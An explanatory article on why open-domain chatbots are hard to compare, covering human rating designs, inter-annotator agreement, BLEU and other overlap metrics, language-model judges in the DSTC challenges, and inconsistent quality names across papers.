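# Why open-domain dialogue systems lack a standard evaluation

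## What it takes to compare two chatbots

An open-domain dialogue system, usually called a chatbot, is a program that converses with people on any topic and has no fixed task. Researchers have built such systems from neural networks since the mid-2010s, and today's run on large language models, but the field never settled on a way to test them. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) found no method that researchers agreed on. Two years earlier, *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (Lee, Lim and Sedoc, 2020) complained that developers rarely tested a new system against its strongest rivals on the same prompts and in the same way. As a result, when two papers each report a better chatbot, readers often cannot tell which one is better.

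### Why conversation is hard to score

Programs that perform a task are easier to compare. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a restaurant finder. The user asks for Italian food near the museum, the program names a place, and the user asks about its price and phone number. An evaluator can check whether the restaurant is Italian and near the museum, and how many turns the search took (a turn is everything one speaker says before the other speaks). *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) points out that evaluators can count completed tasks, but open-ended chat has nothing comparable to count. Evaluators also have to interpret the length of a conversation differently, because a good restaurant search is short, while people who build chatbots usually want users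 to stay and talk.

Chatbots are also hard to compare because one remark can have many good replies. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a caller who tells a 911 operator about a break-in. The operator might ask when it happened, what the burglar took, whether anyone is hurt, or whether the burglar is still in the house, or might just promise to send someone. All five replies are fine, but they share hardly any words, so a program that checks a chatbot's reply against the one reply on file will mark the other four wrong. *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems* (Huang, Zhu and Gao, 2019) treats this as the field's major difficulty, since any dataset holds only a few of the appropriate replies.

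Open-domain dialogue has remained hard to evaluate even as chatbots have improved. *Findings of the First Workshop on Simulating Conversational Intelligence in Chat* (2024), which reports on a shared test of chatbots, still ranked it among the hardest evaluation tasks in language processing. If anything, the criteria have become vaguer, because once nearly every reply is grammatical and on topic, evaluators start asking how human a conversation feels. *GrowLoop* (2026), a paper on evaluating conversation with current models, notes that people without shared training agree far less about this than about answers they can verify.

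### Ways of collecting a judgement

Anyone testing a chatbot has to decide who or what will judge it. In automatic evaluation, a program computes the score, which is cheap and which anyone can repeat. The program may count shared words, or it may be a language-model judge, a model prompted to score or compare responses in place of a person. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46% of the 2025 text-generation papers it examined used such judges, and 43% used human judges.

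*Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of human evaluation, static and interactive. In a static evaluation, researchers take the opening of an existing conversation, usually one between two humans, and have the chatbot write the next reply. Judges read the opening and the reply without talking to the chatbot. In an interactive evaluation, the judge talks with the chatbot and then judges it.

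Static evaluation costs less than live conversation but misses problems that appear only over several turns. A chatbot that contradicts itself, forgets the user's name or tells the same anecdote four times can pass, because the judges see only one reply at a time. Finch and Choi also doubt that an onlooker can say how satisfied the person in the conversation was. Lee and colleagues point to static evaluation's advantage in statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference. Two chatbots can be compared directly on the same prompt, so a hard prompt is equally hard for both. Live conversations go in different directions and can't be paired this way, and Lee and colleagues, citing Venkatesh and colleagues, say that thousands of them are needed for a statistically significant result. They also cite a correlation of 0.6 between ratings of single utterances and ratings of whole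 conversations. The connection is real but loose, since one kind of rating accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other (0.6 squared is 0.36).

Evaluations also differ in the form of the judge's answer. On a rating scale, the judge gives one system a number, for instance from 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees the output of two systems and picks the better one or declares a tie. A rating can't be fully interpreted on its own, which makes ratings less convenient than they look. Smith and colleagues explain that people are better at telling two things apart than at placing one on an absolute scale, that each judge uses the scale differently, and that the pool of judges changes over time. Suppose last year's judges gave a chatbot 3.4 and this year's would give it 3.9. A new chatbot that scores 3.8 this year would look better than the old one if compared with last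 year's score, but worse if compared with this year's. Researchers can avoid this problem by having the judges who rate the new chatbot also rerate the baseline (the existing system they compare it against).

Pairwise comparison avoids most of that drift, but it takes more work as the number of systems grows. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Neither form has become standard. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 text-generation papers from 2024 and 2025 by hand, with dialogue the largest group. Of the 284, 22% used pairwise comparison, 22% a Likert scale (a short row of graded options), 21% some other numeric scale and 26% a plain yes or no.

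Researchers must also choose how much of the conversation each judgment covers. A judge can assess every turn, which draws attention to small differences, or the whole conversation at the end, which reveals patterns that no single turn shows. Judgments made at the end have their own bias. Smith and colleagues cite psychological research in which people gave extra weight to what came first and last, so a chatbot that does badly in the middle may be judged too favorably.

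### How far judges agree

Because judges differ, careful researchers report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often the judges gave the same answer. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people who answer at random will also agree some of the time. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Here is a made-up case in which two judges each mark the same 20 replies as acceptable or not.

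| | Judge B: acceptable | Judge B: not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: acceptable** | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| **Judge A: not acceptable** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The judges agree on 12 + 2 = 14 replies, or 70%, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because both accept most replies. Judge A accepts 80% and Judge B accepts 70%. If each had judged at random at those rates, both would have said "acceptable" 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time and "not acceptable" 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time, for 62% agreement by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21.

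*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians agree on 17 of 20 fetal heart traces, or 85%. Chance alone would produce 52% agreement, so their kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.69. Judges of chatbots seldom agree that closely. In Finch and Choi's paper, one author re-rated 100 conversations from 2020 that users had scored from 1 to 5, and the kappa between author and users was 0.13. Merging the five grades into "low" and "high" raised it only to 0.22.

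A low kappa does not by itself invalidate a comparison. If the judges are merely careless, their errors favour neither system and average out over hundreds of verdicts, which is how Lee and colleagues could rank chatbots with kappas between 0.1 and 0.5 (they used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two judges). But if judges disagree because they want different things from a conversation, the winner depends on who the judges are, and another team with different judges may get a different result.

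### Four things that have to match

According to Lee and colleagues, a comparison is systematic only if it uses exactly the same experimental design, evaluation datasets, models and model responses, and statistical analyses.

*Experimental design* covers what judges are shown and what they are asked to do. Lee and colleagues showed crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks through an online marketplace) two replies in random order and asked them to decide "which response sounds better given the previous things said" or declare a tie. A different system might win if the judges were asked which reply sounds more human. A second team can copy the design only if the first team published it, and Mei and colleagues found the judges' guidelines in about half of the papers they examined.

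The *evaluation set* is the fixed list of prompts or conversation openings. One set that Lee and colleagues used consists largely of questions, such as whether the sky is blue or black. One chatbot replied that the sky was black, and another explained why it is blue. A list like that favours a chatbot that knows facts, while a list of lines from films may not.

Identifying *the models with their responses* takes more than a system's name. BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook, came in versions with 2.7 billion and 90 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and their replies differed in quality. Smith and colleagues note that changing the settings for how a program picks words from a model's predictions can dramatically alter people's verdicts, even if the model stays the same. The responses that judges read reflect both the version and the settings, which is why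 released outputs, meaning published responses or conversation logs that others can judge without running the system, are so important.

The *statistical analysis* has to account for ties. If a chatbot wins 60 comparisons, loses 40 and ties 100, it won 60% of the time with ties excluded and 30% with ties included. Lee and colleagues calculate win rates both ways, and both are legitimate, but a 60% in one paper and a 30% in another could describe identical results. The analysis also has to test whether the lead is larger than chance would produce. Only 9% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read reported statistical metrics, and none worked out beforehand how many judgements it would need.

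### Two invented papers about "fluency"

One hypothetical paper introduces a chatbot named Alder, and another introduces a chatbot named Birch. Both teams used static evaluation with crowdworkers and reported a gain in fluency.

| | Alder's paper | Birch's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 200 lines from films | 150 posts from Twitter |
| "Fluency" means | correct grammar | sounds natural as a reply |
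| Scale | 1 to 5 | 0 to 2 |
| Baseline and its score | Cedar, 3.6 | Dogwood, 1.5 |
| Score of the new chatbot | 4.1 | 1.7 |

Converting both scales to run from 0 to 100 does not settle whether Alder or Birch is better. Birch scores higher, with 85 to Alder's 78 or so, but Alder improved on its baseline by 12.5 points and Birch by only 10, so Alder may be the bigger advance. The conversion is also dubious, because the scales offer different choices. A judge who finds a reply slightly off can give it a 4 on the longer scale, which becomes 75, but has to choose between 50 and 100 on the shorter one.

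Even if Alder's and Birch's judges had used the same scale, they would have meant different things by "fluency". In the test by Lee and colleagues, a prompt asked for help in understanding morality, and one chatbot replied that it was thinking of buying a new bedroom set. The reply is grammatical but doesn't address the prompt. Alder's judges would have given it a 5 and Birch's judges a 0. Real papers differ in the same way. Finch and Choi found nine that rated fluency, using four different scales (0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10) and definitions that ranged from correct grammar to being understandable. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, warn that a shared name like "fluency" implies that results are comparable when they may not be.

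The effect of the prompts is also unknown. Twitter posts are full of abbreviations and half-finished thoughts, so Birch may have been tested on harder material, or people may be more forgiving about replies to tweets. We could tell which if the two papers shared a baseline, but they used different ones, so the two gains are also measured from different starting points. If somebody tested all four chatbots together on one scale from 1 to 5, the scores might be Cedar 3.6, Alder 4.1, Dogwood 3.2 and Birch 3.6. They might equally be Cedar 3.0, Alder 3.5, Dogwood 4.0 and Birch 4.3. Alder beats Birch in the first case and loses to it in the second, and neither paper rules out either result.

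An outsider can compare two chatbots if both chatbots' replies to the same set of prompts are available. The outsider can show each pair of replies to the same judges, ask one question, and analyse the answers in one way. With 200 prompts and three judges for each, that is 600 judgements, which would cost six dollars in wages at the cent per judgement that Lee and colleagues paid. The comparison may find no difference, which is also a useful result. A common definition of fluency or a common scale would not be enough to compare the chatbots. A common baseline would help only if the same judges rated it on the same prompts alongside both new chatbots.

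Comparing two chatbots requires replies from both to the same prompts. Alder answered only the film lines and Birch only the tweets, so their published replies cannot be paired. Somebody has to run one of the chatbots on the other's prompts, and if neither team has released its program, only the two teams can do that. Single replies also cannot test a claim about whole conversations, such as that Birch repeats itself less. To test such a claim, an outsider would need working copies of both chatbots or logs of conversations that people held with each under the same instructions.

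## Automatic scores, from word overlap to language models as judges

A program that scored conversations the way people do would make chatbots much easier to compare, because its standards would not drift as those of human judges do. Chatbot researchers first borrowed scoring programs from machine translation, then built their own, and now often prompt a large language model for a score. No computed score has become the common standard. Scores from the borrowed programs barely correlated with people's ratings, and scores from language models depend heavily on which model is used.

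### Counting shared word sequences

The best-known borrowed score is BLEU, a translation metric from 2002. It compares a program's output with a reference, which is a text that a person produced for the same input. For a chatbot, the reference is usually the reply that the next speaker gave in a recorded conversation. BLEU looks at n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, and works out what share of the chatbot's n-grams also occur in the reference:

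P_n = (n-grams in the reply that match the reference) / (all n-grams in the reply)

It then combines the shares for lengths 1 to N:

BLEU-N = b × (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

The factor b is a brevity penalty. If the reply is shorter than the reference, b is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c is the number in the reply. Otherwise, b is 1. N is most often 4.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two friends planning an evening. One suggests a movie, and the recorded answer is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The first reply in this table comes from the paper, and the other two are made up.

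| Reply | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₄ | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out! | 0/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Nah, I hate movies, let's do something else. | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0/5 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Nah, I love that stuff, let's do something active. | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The reply about the Turing film is good but scores zero because it has no word in common with the reference. The second reply means almost the same as the reference, but it also scores zero because no run of four words matches, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. The third reply scores highest even though it hardly makes sense, since the speaker turns down a movie while saying they love movies.

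Modern versions of BLEU add a small constant so that having no matches at one phrase length does not make the whole score zero. BLEU works better on translations than on dialogue because a translation has fewer right answers. It was also designed for use with several references, but recorded conversations normally supply only one.

Other borrowed metrics allow looser matches. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the two replies share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and METEOR also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches. Embedding metrics represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways, and use these to measure how close the two replies are.

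### How the metrics compared with people

Liu and colleagues checked all of these against human ratings. They used casual exchanges from Twitter and conversations from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. They took 20 conversation openings from each source and gave each one five replies: one drawn at random, three from chatbots of the time and one from a person. Twenty-five volunteers from their computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. The researchers dropped two volunteers who barely agreed with the rest.

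The table shows Spearman rank correlations. A value of 1 means the metric ranks the replies in the same order as people do, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

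None of the metrics had a statistically significant correlation on Ubuntu. The two halves of the volunteer group agreed almost perfectly, so erratic volunteers can't be the reason.

Even the 0.34 correlation for BLEU-4 on Twitter makes the metric look better than it is. Only four replies scored above one in a billion, so nearly all of the correlation came from the small constant, which lets shorter matches count a little. BLEU-2's correlation dropped from 0.36 to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words. The embedding metrics also made mistakes. In one exchange, a Twitter user felt sadder than ever and asked whether a friend really wanted to hear the long story. The candidate reply, "i know, i'm just so happy for you", scored well, probably because "happy" is close to the word "welcome" in the reference reply.

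These metrics could still make a paper's results look convincing. On Ubuntu, the embedding average gave a neural retrieval model 0.650 and the better of two simple keyword-matching systems 0.571, each ±0.003. A reader would conclude that the neural model was clearly better, although the metric had no detectable relation to what people thought of the replies.

Liu and colleagues used a small sample of forty openings, and they say BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 might do better on a larger one. The problem comes from matching each reply against a single reference, so it remains even with better chatbots than the long-obsolete ones they tested.

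A metric that misjudges single replies could still rank whole chatbots correctly if its errors averaged out. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk with ten chatbots and rate them, then compared the average ratings with metric scores. The word-overlap metrics tended to give higher scores to the chatbots that people rated lower, with Pearson correlations of −0.883 for BLEU-4, −0.799 for ROUGE-L and −0.321 for METEOR.

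They also tried metrics that need no reference. One of these, FED, uses a language model to calculate how much more likely a stock positive reply to the conversation is than a stock negative one. FED's correlation was 0.590 overall, but 0.841 on whether a chatbot repeats itself, 0.028 on whether it is interesting and −0.339 on whether it is fun. Another such metric, USR, had a correlation of −0.230.

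Correlations based on only ten chatbots are imprecise. A standard 95% interval runs from about −0.97 to −0.57 for BLEU-4, from −0.79 to 0.39 for METEOR and from −0.06 to 0.89 for FED. So BLEU-4 tended to be higher for the chatbots that people rated lower, while FED may have been very useful or no use at all. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the ten chatbots were five models, each tested with and without an invented personality. Ji and colleagues also computed the word-overlap scores on a fixed set of test conversations, not on the ones that the crowdworkers had and rated, which may account for some of the mismatch between scores and ratings.

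Ji and colleagues report that the sixth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC), one of a series of research competitions, had nevertheless used such metrics to decide which chatbots people would judge. If a metric ranks chatbots backwards, this procedure removes the best ones before people can judge them.

### Prompted judges at DSTC 11 and DSTC 12

A language-model judge takes a prompt containing the conversation, a description of the quality to be rated and a scale, and returns a number. It needs no reference or stock remarks. Two later rounds of DSTC tested how well these numbers match human ratings.

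In the 2023 round, described in *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the organisers asked for metrics that work in English, Chinese and Spanish. The winning team combined a smaller language model with prompts to ChatGPT. The rank correlation between its scores and human ratings was 0.49 on single replies, against 0.18 for the organisers' baseline, and 0.69 against 0.50 on whole conversations. The whole-conversation figures give each language equal weight, although the Spanish part had only three conversations. On paraphrased English conversations, the same team's correlation was 0.30, below the baseline's 0.48. The organisers concluded that automatic evaluation was still an open problem.

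*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, DSTC 12, which switched entirely to evaluating whole conversations, on up to ten qualities: empathy, trust, skill, talent, capability, relevance, non-repetition, proactivity, curiosity and overall quality. Students chatted with a bot for about 15 turns, then filled in a survey. Teams could develop their metrics on 185 conversations from 2023 and early 2024, with bots such as BlenderBot 3 and early versions of ChatGPT. The test set had 120 conversations from late 2024 with six bots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Mistral. Teams could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

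The organisers' baseline was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, given a single prompt that listed all the qualities. Only two teams entered, and neither beat the baseline's average rank correlation of 0.168. Team 1 averaged 0.150 and Team 2 averaged 0.136. The baseline did best on non-repetition (0.39) and overall quality (0.38). All three had negative correlations on skill.

The organisers ignored minus signs in the averages because they suspected that some teams had scored a quality in reverse. Team 1's −0.22 on skill counted as 0.22 in its favour. With the signs kept, the averages are 0.12 for the baseline, 0.09 for Team 2 and 0.06 for Team 1, so Team 2 moves ahead of Team 1.

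Team 1's paper, *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025), helps to explain the low scores. The team entered one system that prompted language models, two trained on human ratings, and a mixture. One of the trained systems reached 0.79 on relevance on the conversations the team had held back for checking, but −0.10 on the test set. The human ratings had changed between the two sets. Relevance ran from 0 to 100 in the first, with most scores between 6 and 10, and from 1 to 10 in the second. Each conversation also had just one rater.

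The test conversations came from only six participants, so the human ranking of the 120 conversations may partly reflect who rated them, which no metric could predict from the text. This may explain some of the low correlations between the metrics and the human scores. It is a less convincing explanation for why every automatic metric favoured Mistral when people ranked it much lower. A leaderboard based on any of these metrics would have placed Mistral too high.

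### Larger judges

The size limit at DSTC 12 excluded the strongest judges. Studies from 2026 that used larger judges report mixed results on how well the judges' scores match human ratings. In *MultiTalk* (2026), a study of speech systems that take part in group conversations, scores from the open model Gemma-4-31B had rank correlations of at least 0.84 with human ratings across 100 samples. The paper recommends such judges as a reproducible substitute for human raters during development. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) also reports very high correlations.

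But in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reached only 0.34 on intentionality and 0.35 on style, even after much work on the prompt. *StoryMI* (2026), which generated counselling conversations, found correlations of 0.33 for depth and 0.36 for progress, and below 0.10 for coherence, naturalness, empathy and adherence to the counselling method. The human raters agreed well about adherence, with a kappa of 0.79, so at least for adherence, the low correlation was due to the judge's errors rather than disagreement among the raters.

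Some of the disagreement comes from the chatbots under test. *ES-MemEval* (2026) compared a judge with people on two versions of an emotional-support chatbot. The judge and the people gave the same score 70% of the time for the first version, with a kappa of 0.57, and 86.7% of the time for the second, with a kappa of only 0.19. People had given nearly everything from the second version high marks, so chance alone would have produced most of the agreement. This will happen more often as chatbots improve, because when people rate replies almost equally, a judge can't match their ranking.

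### The same chatbots under two judges

Even a judge that ranks well may use the rating scale differently from other judges. In *From What to Respond to When to Respond*, Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) built TIMER, a chatbot that sometimes waits before it answers, as a person out walking the dog might. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored TIMER and other systems on scales from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o then scored the same outputs under the same instructions.

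| Quality | Average from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average from GPT-4o | Rank correlation between the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of a reply | 3.01 | 4.44 | 0.92 |
| Whether a reply fits the time elapsed | 2.44 | 3.33 | 0.88 |
| Coherence of a conversation | 3.36 | 3.99 | 0.90 |
| Whether the delays are appropriate | 2.46 | 3.21 | 1.00 |
| Whether a conversation fits the time elapsed | 2.02 | 3.05 | 1.00 |

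GPT-4o gave higher scores on every quality, by 0.6 to 1.4 points, but the two judges ranked the systems in nearly the same order. The evidence for this agreement is weaker in the last three rows, which cover only five systems. With five systems, a correlation of 0.90 means that two adjacent systems swapped ranks.

Scores from different judges therefore can't be compared across papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave TIMER 3.84 for naturalness, well above the 3.01 it gave on average. If another paper had used GPT-4o and reported 4.44 for its own chatbot, that chatbot would seem far more natural than TIMER, even though GPT-4o gave the systems here 4.44 on average. Readers also couldn't merge the two papers' rankings if the papers, like Alder's and Birch's, had no chatbot in common.

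Two judges can also agree and both be wrong, which is the main theme of *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026). Jang and colleagues checked for this by asking graduate students to compare TIMER with GPT-4o, which was also one of the judges. The students agreed with both judges that GPT-4o's replies were more natural (57% to 19%, the rest ties) and that TIMER's were better suited to the time elapsed (54% to 22%). On whole conversations, both judges had ranked TIMER first for timing, but the students preferred it by only 40% to 37%, which could be chance.

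Published chat benchmarks have the same problem with scales. *JudgeArena* (2026), a toolkit for running such tests, lists the judges that several well-known benchmarks used. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. In the first version of Arena-Hard, a later GPT-4 model compares two answers and chooses one of five verdicts. The second version comes with GPT-4.1 as its default judge, but its official leaderboard used Gemini 2.5, so a team that runs the benchmark with the default judge gets scores that aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

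### Keeping a judge fixed

Language-model judges are appealing because they are cheap and work on any released outputs. Another team can also repeat the evaluation with the same model and prompt, although this is harder than it sounds.

Replacing a judge model with its next version can change the result. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, though it still wrote a specific justification for each, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed from version 3.1. Between two versions of Qwen, 37% of the top group changed. These are rankings of single documents, which shift more easily than the averages over many replies that Jang and colleagues compared, and research proposals aren't conversations. The newer Mistral model didn't give such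 uniform scores to code reviews, so it is hard to know in advance whether a new version is safe to use. Zhang and Yang suggest checking with about 200 trial scores on similar material.

Their experiment also shows why unpublished prompts matter. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the variation in the new Mistral model's scores but made no difference to the old model's. A team that knows which judge a paper used but has to guess the prompt may get quite different scores.

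The provider of a commercial judge decides how long the model stays available. During the study of essay scoring in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a provider reclassified one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4, as a legacy model. It had already scored the Portuguese essays, but it refused all 12 test requests sent before the English ones, so the study has no English scores from it. Some model names are aliases, which a provider can later point to a different model. Even a fixed version may give different verdicts on the same comparison. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran each comparison ten times on one frozen version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the randomness setting at zero, and the verdicts still varied.

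Even a judge that gives the same verdict each time may be biased. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that stronger judges still favour responses for their position or length, though less than weaker judges do. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures how consistent a judge's verdicts are separately from how well they agree with people's.

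Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose a checklist for papers that use these judges. The checklist includes the model's version, date of access, settings and prompt structure, and an open alternative if the judge is proprietary. Researchers can keep a copy of an open model, so no provider can withdraw it, but they still have to record which model they used. The DSTC 12 baseline was an open model, and the organisers printed its prompt in full. They call the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but Elizabeth and colleagues call it Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is a different model.

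Publishing a chatbot's replies partly protects against these problems. If a judge becomes unavailable, its old scores are no longer useful for comparison, but a new judge can score the published replies alongside a new chatbot's replies to the same prompts.

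## How twenty papers from 2018 to 2020 measured chatbots

Researchers knew that automatic scores were weak, so most chatbot papers also reported human judgments of the replies. In 2020, Finch and Choi read 20 recent papers to see what researchers asked the human judges, and found that few teams asked the same thing. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that researchers still choose their measures separately for each paper.

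### What the papers measured

Finch and Choi chose papers published since 2018, mostly at leading conferences. Some of the chatbots drew on a database of facts, some had an invented personality, and some tried to respond to the user's emotions. The papers aren't a random sample, so the counts may not hold for the whole field.

Seventeen of the 20 papers used automatic metrics and 16 used static evaluation. Only two used interactive evaluation, in which judges talk with the chatbot. Fourteen combined automatic metrics with static evaluation, and none used all three methods. The static count should probably be 17, because it leaves out *Knowledge Diffusion for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2018), whose human ratings Finch and Choi list elsewhere.

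The papers used 11 automatic metrics, five of which appeared in only one paper each. BLEU came closest to being standard, appearing in 14 of the 20 papers. The next most common were Distinct, which measures how varied a chatbot's wording is (nine papers), and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the recorded replies (seven).

The human evaluations had even less in common. Sixteen papers asked judges about named qualities, and together they used 21 names, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. Nine papers rated fluency and four rated informativeness, but no other name appeared in more than three. Of the 120 possible pairs of these papers, 48 shared at least one name, but only 18 shared one other than fluency.

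Even papers that measured a quality by the same name often used different scales. The nine papers that measured fluency used four scales between them. The most common, 1 to 5, appeared in four papers, and only 8 of the 36 possible pairs of these papers used the same scale.

### One idea, several names

Several of the 21 names meant the same thing. Li and Sun asked judges whether a reply was fluent and grammatical and called this consistency, while Qiu and colleagues asked whether it was grammatical and called this readability. The papers used six names for whether a reply fits what the user just said: relevance, appropriateness, coherence, context coherence, logic and sensibleness.

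Other names covered more than one idea. Luo and colleagues used "coherence" to mean that a reply was relevant to the input, while Wu and colleagues used it to mean that a whole dialogue was free of irrelevant or illogical responses. A chatbot that responds sensibly to each remark but contradicts itself ten turns later could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Young and colleagues defined informativeness as giving new information, while Tian and colleagues defined it as using unique words and clauses that covered several topics. A rambling reply could meet the second definition without telling the user anything.

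Finch and Choi collected the definitions, grouped the ones that seemed to describe the same quality, and proposed eight dimensions for general use.

| Proposed dimension | Names it replaces | What judges should assess |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | fluency, readability, grammaticality | Replies have no errors of grammar or meaning |
| Relevance | relevance, appropriateness, coherence, context coherence, logic, sensibleness | Replies are on topic |
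| Informativeness | informativeness, specificity, diversity | Replies give specific information that suits the context |
| Emotional understanding | emotion, empathy | Replies recognise the user's feelings and respond suitably |
| Engagingness | engagingness | Replies engage the user and serve the user's aims |
| Consistency | consistency | Replies don't contradict what is known about the chatbot |
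| Proactivity | proactivity | Replies move the conversation on to other topics |
| Quality | quality, humanness | The dialogue is good and satisfying overall |

They moved Li and Sun's "consistency" to grammaticality, which matches its definition. They dropped the two remaining names, correctness and knowledge relevance, because these apply only to chatbots that are supposed to supply facts.

The list is a sensible starting point for new studies, but old results can't be relabelled to fit it. Lin and colleagues defined fluency as being understandable, and "me want go home" is understandable but ungrammatical. Relabelling their scores as grammaticality would change what the judges said. Diversity doesn't fit under informativeness either, because Qiu and colleagues used it to mean varied wording, and a reply can have varied wording and still be vague.

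As with Alder and Birch, new studies would need matching scales, judges and prompts as well as matching names. In Finch and Choi's own experiment, one of them re-rated conversations that users had scored. The results suggest that raters can disagree a lot even when they use the same name and scale.

### An expert and the users

The 100 conversations came from the 2020 Alexa Prize, a competition for university chatbots. Users had rated the overall quality of each conversation on a five-level scale, and Finch and Choi took 20 from each level, all at least three turns long. One author, an expert with more than three years' experience in dialogue systems research, re-rated them on all eight dimensions.

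| Overall quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with this score from the user | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Conversations with this score from the expert | 36 | 20 | 13 | 28 | 3 | 2.4 |

With these totals, chance alone would produce 20 matching scores, so a kappa of 0.13 means the expert and the user gave the same score to about 30 of the 100 conversations. If the scores are merged into low (1 or 2) and high (3 to 5), chance would produce 49 matches, and the kappa of 0.22 corresponds to about 60.

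Finch and Choi see this as preliminary support for their view that an onlooker can't tell how satisfied the person in the conversation was. They may be right, but a single expert can't establish it, because two users or two experts might have disagreed just as much about the same conversation. The expert also wasn't independent, since the conversations were with the team's own chatbot. The expert still gave lower scores than the users did, so any loyalty to the chatbot didn't make the expert generous, but a second reader from outside the team would have made the result much easier to interpret.

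Finch and Choi also found that relevance and proactivity were the dimensions most clearly related to overall quality. The expert's average rating for relevance rose from 1.9 in conversations the expert scored 1 overall to 4.3 in those scored 5. When the conversations are grouped by the users' overall scores instead, the average rises only from 2.2 to 3.3. Part of the difference may be because the expert gave both ratings in the first comparison, and a reader who dislikes a conversation is likely to mark down everything about it.

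The experiment couldn't show whether users care about grammaticality, consistency or emotional understanding, because the ratings for each varied too little. Grammaticality and consistency stayed near 5 because the team had curated the chatbot's replies by hand, while emotional understanding, which the team hadn't tried to build, stayed near 1.

### The same confusion in text generation at large

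Chatbot researchers were no more careless than others working on text generation. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) searched all 578 papers from the main specialist meetings on text generation between 2000 and 2019, and found 165 with a human evaluation. Of these, 21 were about generating turns in a dialogue, and most of the others were about tasks such as summarising documents or describing data in words.

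The 165 papers contained 478 evaluations that each measured one quality, and they used 204 different names for these qualities. Howcroft and colleagues worked out what each evaluation had measured and reduced the 204 names to 71 qualities. "Fluency" stood for 15 different qualities or combinations of qualities, "readability" for 10 and "coherence" for 8.

People reviewing the papers often had to guess what an evaluation measured, because 279 of the 478 evaluations came with no definition and 311 didn't give the question that judges answered. Fifty of the questions they did find asked about several qualities at once, such as how grammatical and readable a text is. A judge who finds a text grammatical but hard to read has to decide which matters more, and different judges may decide differently.

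The figure of 71 is uncertain. When nine authors independently classified ten papers, they agreed little on which quality each evaluation measured (Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa, was 0.12). Working in pairs raised alpha to 0.19. They improved their guidelines before the final round, but another team could easily have arrived at 60 qualities or 90. Finch and Choi, who also grouped definitions by hand, report no agreement test for their eight qualities.

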